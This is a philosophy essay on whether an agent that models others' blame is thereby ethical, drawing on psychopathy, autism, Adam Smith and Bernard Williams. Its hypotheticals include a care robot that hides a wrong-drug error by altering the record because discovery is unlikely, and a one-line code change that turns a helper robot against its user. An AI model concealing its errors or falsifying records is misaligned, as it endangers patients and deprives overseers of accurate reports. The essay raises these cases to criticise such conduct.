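None of these experiments includes recognition, partly because nobody in them asks a machine for its reasons. Engineers could change that in Stag Hunt by letting a hunter complain when its partner fails to join the hunt, and letting the partner reply, perhaps that a flooded river kept it from the stag. If the hunter dropped the complaint only when the reply was true and relevant, an agent with the goal of keeping its partner's good opinion would have to learn what counts as an excuse.

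## Whether modelling the judgement of others is enough, or needed

Suppose engineers build a care robot that predicts blame, understands when people are holding it answerable, and can tell a good excuse from a bad one. Critics of the reflexive account can still argue that the robot might not be an ethical agent, because a model of other people's judgement isn't enough. They can also argue that something could be an ethical agent without having such a model.

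### A swindler and a program that swindles

A man goes from door to door selling roof repairs to elderly people who don't need them. He picks customers who live alone, gives a false name and never works in the same street twice. He does this because he knows what his customers and their families would think of him if they found out, and he probably thinks about blame more often than an honest roofer does.

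A swindler does wrong, so he is an ethical agent, but his ability to predict blame can't be what makes him one. A gang could train a program on thousands of past frauds to write the messages that bring in the most money and the fewest complaints, and the program might predict blame better than he does. People would want the police to shut it down and arrest the gang, but they wouldn't think the program should feel ashamed.

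Unlike the program, the swindler understands that his customers would hold him answerable. They would ask how he could do such a thing, and he knows that "I needed a new van" would not satisfy them. If the reflexive account requires this kind of recognition as well as prediction, it is right about both the swindler and the program.

The account has a bigger problem if it also requires agents to care how others see them. The swindler fears the police, but he may not care what his customers think of him. The account would then imply that he is not an ethical agent and that his frauds are no more wrong than hail damage to the same roofs. Watson noticed a similar problem with the view that blame is a demand.

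A defender can reply that an agent only has to be *able* to care how others judge it. The swindler might be mortified if his mother found out, and he could have cared about his customers' judgement in the same way. This reply applies to most swindlers, but it doesn't settle how to classify people who cannot care how others judge them.

### Psychopathy and theory of mind

People with psychopathy may show that a good model of other people's minds does not by itself produce concern. Psychologists use the term for a group of personality traits that includes manipulating others, feeling little empathy and showing little remorse. People with these traits test the reflexive account only if they understand what others think and are unmoved by it, not if they harm others because they lack that understanding.

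Blair et al. (1996), in *Theory of Mind in the Psychopath*, gave 25 psychopaths and 25 other prisoners an advanced test of theory of mind and found no difference between the groups. *Feeling, caring, knowing*, a later study of boys, included questions about what people think and what they think about one another's thoughts. It reports that every boy in the group with psychopathic tendencies got the maximum score of 14.

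*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory of mind tasks. The correlation was −0.126, so the traits account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores. A study would need about 388 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, so Blair et al. could easily have missed it with 50. Song and colleagues conclude that poor theory of mind is not a core part of psychopathy. They also suggest that some manipulation may rely on flattery and guesswork instead of real insight into the victim.

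The direction of the effect may depend on which trait researchers measure. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, Gillespie and Abu-Akel showed 92 adults a short film about four friends having dinner and asked what the characters were thinking and feeling. People who scored higher for meanness, which includes callousness and lack of remorse, made fewer mistakes. But most participants were young women from a university or the surrounding community, and the researchers measured traits with a questionnaire, so the result may not apply to violent offenders.

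Psychopathy seems to involve a problem with feeling more than with understanding. Blair (2005), in *Responding to the emotions of others*, argues that empathy is a loose collection of partly separate systems, so someone could understand another person's distress without responding to it emotionally. According to *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a study of 110 adults by Lockwood and colleagues linked psychopathic traits to sharing less of other people's feelings, but not to difficulty taking their perspective.

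These tests mostly ask about characters in stories, films or photographs, so they don't show whether a psychopath understands how people see *him*. But someone who can follow a stranger's thoughts can probably follow at least some thoughts about himself. If so, a psychopath may know all his life what others think he ought to do and never internalise it. That would be a problem for Dix, who says it is "just a short step" from other people's judgement to an internalised "ought".

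It is harder to say whether he is an ethical agent. Anyone who thinks an ethical agent must recognise other people's authority to make demands will say he isn't. Others would point out that he knows he is hurting people and could choose to stop. The evidence about theory of mind cannot settle this, since both sides can agree about what he understands.

### One line of code

People's understanding of others is difficult to separate from their caring about them, but an engineer can change a robot's goal and leave everything else alone. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) did this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a robot that helps someone in a shell game.

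In Vanderelst and Winfield's story, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups, and a woman bets on which one. Her robot assistant, Walter, can see through the cups. Vanderelst and Winfield acted out a similar game with two humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall, one playing the assistant and the other the woman. Two marked places on the floor stood for the cups, and only the assistant knew which was correct.

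The assistant worked out from the woman's direction which place she was heading for. Like Winfield's other robots, it then simulated each action open to it: doing nothing, going to either place itself, or pointing to either one. It assumed that she would go wherever it pointed, and scored how desirable each outcome was. The researchers produced three different kinds of behaviour by changing only the line of code that calculated this score.

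| Robot | If the woman heads for the correct place | If she heads for the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethical** | It does nothing. | It points to the correct place, and she changes direction. |
| **Competitive** | It goes there itself and blocks her. | It goes to the correct place itself and lets her lose. |
| **Aggressive** | It points to the wrong place, and she changes direction. | It does nothing. |

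The ethical and aggressive robots use the same knowledge of what the woman wants and how she will respond to advice, and differ only by a minus sign. The ethical robot prefers whatever is best for her, while the aggressive one prefers whatever is worst for her, even though it gains nothing by this.

None of these robots models how the woman sees it, but a robot that did could be changed in the same way. An assistant that could predict her suspicion would be better at cheating her. It could point to the correct cup when she bet a little, to win her trust, and to the wrong one when she bet her savings.

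Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that robots are only tools and that people must always be responsible for what they do, but their experiment doesn't establish this on its own. A pharmacist's knowledge also lets her cure or poison people, and she is answerable partly because she could do either. But she can ask whether her aims are good, and the robots can't ask this about the line of code that sets theirs. Predicting that the woman would be angry would only give them one more outcome to score.

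### Felt shame and emulated shame

A defender of the reflexive account can reply that it requires more than prediction. Dix begins his fully reflexive view with shame and obligation. A robot that was ashamed to cheat the woman would have a reason not to point to the wrong cup, but this reply works for machines only if they can be ashamed.

Engineers might build a functional copy of shame, which would do in a robot what shame does in people. It would start when the robot judged that it had let somebody down, ease if the robot turned out to have a good excuse, and push the robot to put things right. A robot that only lowers its head after a mistake copies the look of shame without these functions.

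The copy would also have to be about the mistake. Suppose the care robot could stop the signal by deleting its record of giving the wrong drug. If it did this whenever it could, the signal would just be a nuisance it had learned to get rid of. A nurse who is ashamed of what she did to a patient might also wish she could forget it, but she knows that forgetting would not undo it.

Dix would probably accept such a copy, since he thinks there is arguably no hard difference between an emotion and an emulated one. But his example of the abused household robot is about how responsible its owner would feel. It doesn't show that the robot is hurt, or that a robot built the same way would be ashamed.

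One objection is that shame is painful by nature, so a state that doesn't feel like anything is at most a judgement that one has done badly. Dix quotes the psychologist William James, who held that an emotion *is* the feeling of changes in one's body, which would make an unfelt emotion a contradiction. Dix adds that psychologists have since revised and debated this theory. He needs a rival theory that defines emotions by what they do.

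Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends this sort of view for beliefs and intentions, arguing that an artificial agent has them if its internal states play the right roles, as many philosophers already say of companies and other groups. The view is easier to accept for beliefs than for shame. Someone can believe that Paris is in France without feeling anything, but a man who said he was deeply ashamed while feeling perfectly comfortable would seem not to understand the word.

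Even if unfelt shame isn't really shame, it might do enough to make a robot answerable. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, but that an agent without consciousness could not play certain roles in the moral community. For example, the patient's daughter might want the care robot to suffer for what it did to her mother. A robot with only a functional copy of shame could not suffer, but it could admit its fault for the right reasons and change its conduct. Answerability depends more on whether the copy responds to having done wrong or only to being blamed, and a robot that felt shame could also respond only to blame.

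### Autism and the need to read other minds

Even if modelling other people's judgement is not enough to make an agent ethical, every ethical agent might still need to do it. Philosophers have used autism to test a related claim about empathy.

Dix treats autism as evidence for his theory. He notes that autistic people can have difficulty understanding both other people's beliefs and their own emotions, which suggests that the two abilities are closely connected. But if an ethical agent needed a good model of how others see it, some autistic people might not be full ethical agents. Dix doesn't draw this conclusion, and few people would accept it.

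In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compares autism with psychopathy. Psychopaths' indifference to morality is often attributed to a lack of empathy. Researchers have also claimed that autistic people lack empathy, but it is far from clear that autistic people are indifferent to morality. Kennett argues that the moral thinking of high-functioning autistic people supports Immanuel Kant's view of moral agency over David Hume's. Hume based morality on sympathy with other people's feelings, whereas for Kant a moral agent acts out of respect for reasons and duty. A man who can't tell from a colleague's face that she is upset may still refuse to lie to her because he thinks she is entitled to the truth.

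Critics reply that Kennett underestimates autistic people's empathy. Someone can miss the signs that a friend is unhappy and still care a great deal once he knows. Lockwood and colleagues found evidence for this reply: autistic traits were linked to difficulty in taking another person's perspective, but not to sharing less of other people's feelings. The reply supports Hume more than it supports the reflexive account, which requires perspective-taking.

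Others think feelings can have a place in a Kantian account without being essential. *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* discusses someone who visits a sick friend only because it is right. Most patients would prefer a visitor who cared about them, but the article argues that compassionate feelings aren't strictly necessary for virtue on Kant's view, so some neurodiverse people can count as virtuous even though Aristotle's theory would exclude them.

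To use autism against the reflexive account, a critic must also show that autistic people have trouble modelling how others judge them. An experiment by Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011), reported in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, seemed to show this. An observer's presence did not change how autistic adults donated. It did improve their performance on a test of attention, so they had not ignored the observer. Izuma and colleagues concluded that autistic people cannot take into account what others think of them.

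Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. *Reputation management* (2013) tested 19 autistic and 20 other adults, and gave some of them a motive to impress the observer, who would later have the chance to donate to them. It concluded that autistic adults can manage their reputations but are less inclined to. *Audience effects* points out that about 30 per cent of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people more sensitive to being watched. Donations are also an imperfect measure of concern for reputation, because they may partly reflect what people think of the charities. *Reduced social preferences in autism* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2012) found that 16 autistic adults gave less than others overall, and especially little to charities that help people.

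The difference in ability may also be small. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, autistic boys scored an average of 13.2 out of 14 on questions about other people's thoughts, and boys in the comparison group averaged 13.9. Autism therefore doesn't provide a clear example of an ethical agent with *no* model of how others judge it.

The study of autistic adults by Izuma and colleagues counts against requiring an ethical agent to care much about other people's opinions. If those adults gave the same amount whether or not anyone was watching, nobody would think them less capable of right and wrong, and many people would think better of them.

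### Doing right against everyone's opinion

Someone can also fully understand other people's judgement and reject it. A woman might hide a runaway slave in her barn when everyone else in her town thinks runaways should go back to their owners. She knows that her neighbours would call her a thief and that her family would be ashamed of her.

She is an ethical agent on the reflexive account, since she knows exactly how others would judge her. But that knowledge only gives her a reason to send the man away, so it can't explain why she does the right thing. She hides him because he is a human being whom nobody is entitled to own.

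She also seems to be a counterexample to Dix's closing suggestion. He writes that we may soon have machines that know they would be perceived as doing wrong, and that this is arguably "very close to what it means to do wrong". The woman knows she would be perceived as doing wrong, but she is doing right. The suggestion is more plausible if Dix only means that this knowledge separates wrongdoing from malfunctioning. Even then, it leaves out people who do wrong with everyone's approval, such as a slaveholder in the same town who expects nobody to blame him.

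A defender might say that the woman has other judges in mind. The runaway would approve of what she does, and she may believe that God would too. Many dissenters do think this way. But she still has to decide whose judgement to follow, and she can't decide that by asking what most people think.

### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

Adam Smith drew the relevant distinction in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought that people want both to be praised and to be *praiseworthy*, which means deserving praise whether or not they get it, and that they dread both being blamed and deserving blame.

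These desires usually go together, but not always. Smith observed that a woman who wears make-up should take little pride in compliments on her complexion. He also discussed Jean Calas, whom a court in Toulouse wrongly convicted of murdering his son and put to death in 1762. Knowing that people thought him a murderer tormented Calas, even though he knew he had not killed anyone. His judges were wrong about the facts, while the neighbours of the woman with the barn were wrong about morality. In both cases, knowing how one is perceived is not enough to know that one has done wrong.

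Smith would have agreed with Dix about how moral judgement begins. He thought that someone who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because he would lack the mirror that society provides. But Smith also thought that people learn to imagine an *impartial spectator*, who knows what really happened and has no stake in it, and that they can appeal to this spectator when the people around them are wrong.

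This suggests that the "short step to an internalised 'ought'" requires an agent to be able to think that other people's opinions are mistaken. An agent that has only absorbed those opinions will want praise and fear blame even when nobody is there, but it cannot yet want to deserve praise. A robot trained to please an imaginary ward sister would not have taken this step if she approved of everything the real one approved of.

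### An observer whom the agent respects

In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Bernard Williams defended shame, which many philosophers have distrusted because it seems to make a person dependent on other people's opinions. He agreed that shame involves the thought of being seen, but argued that the imagined observer must be someone whose reactions the agent would respect. People can be quite unmoved by the contempt of someone whose opinion they despise.

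One of his examples is Ajax, the hero of a play by Sophocles. In a fit of madness, Ajax slaughters a herd of animals, believing that they are the Greek commanders who insulted him. When he recovers, he can't bear the thought of facing his father. His father isn't there and has said nothing, but Ajax is ashamed because he shares the standards by which his father would judge him.

On this view, the woman who hides the runaway can have a sense of shame without giving in to her neighbours. She would be ashamed to send him away, because someone she respected would think it cowardly. This imagined observer might be a dead grandmother, or nobody in particular.

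This is the best way to repair the reflexive account, but it changes what the account says. If the woman respects her grandmother's judgement more than her neighbours' only because it matters more to her, she is in the same position as a gangster who would be ashamed to disappoint his boss. If she respects it more because her grandmother was fair and saw people clearly, she is relying on a standard of good judgement that doesn't depend on what anyone actually thinks.

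Williams would disagree that the observer is now unnecessary. He rejected the assumption that the observer must either represent the neighbours' opinions or repeat the agent's own. Imagining someone else's reaction can show a person something she had missed, and it keeps her conscience connected to a life with other people. Others therefore still have a real role in shame, though they no longer decide what is shameful.

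For a robot, it matters who chooses the observer. Engineers could program the care robot to imagine how an excellent nurse would react and do whatever she would approve of. Gudmunsen argues that many artificial systems rely on *moral deference*, taking their moral conclusions from someone else, and so are not responsible for what they do. The care robot would be deferring even if the imaginary nurse were always right. To respect her judgement, it would have to understand why she was worth listening to, and be able to notice if she was not.

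### Two care robots

In a hypothetical case, two versions of the care robot each give a patient the wrong drug, and nobody sees. If the doctors find out, they can treat her before the drug does serious harm. Both robots can predict how people will react.

One version of the agent tries to minimise blame. It expects 60 points of blame if it reports the mistake, and 90 if it hides the mistake and somebody finds out. It estimates the chance of discovery at 10 per cent.

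- Reporting: 60 points
- Hiding: 0.1 × 90 = 9 points

The robot alters the record. It would report the mistake only if the chance of discovery were more than two-thirds, because 90 × 2/3 = 60. If its engineers raised the blame for hiding to 700 points, the expected blame for hiding would be 0.1 × 700 = 70, and the robot would report. But if the chance of discovery then fell to 5 per cent, the expected blame would be 35 points, and the robot would alter the record again.

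The other version expects the same 60 points of blame, but it wakes a doctor because the patient needs treatment. The family is furious with it in the morning. The nurses are angry too, because people on this ward keep quiet about mistakes, and the report will bring in an inspector.

If knowing that others would see your act as wrong were close to doing wrong, the robot that woke the doctor would be closer to wrongdoing than the one that altered the record, at least in the nurses' eyes. Dix could reply that the family would condemn the cover-up if they knew about it, but he would need to explain why their judgement counts for more than the nurses'. The obvious explanation is that the patient was in danger and the family was entitled to know.

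Whether the robot that altered the record did wrong depends on what it could do besides model blame. If it could only add up points of blame, it has a badly designed scoring system, and the engineers should replace it. If it had the same model of blame but also understood that the patient needed treatment, could have acted for that reason, and hid the mistake anyway, it did wrong, just as a nurse who hid the mistake out of cowardice would have.

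The robot that woke the doctor could have done so without any model of blame, since the patient's need was reason enough. But in the morning, without some grasp of how the daughter sees what it did, it could not understand why she is angry when her mother is already recovering, or that she wants more than a list of the night's events. Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. A robot with no model of other people's judgement might be the first kind of agent, able to do right or wrong but not to answer the daughter.
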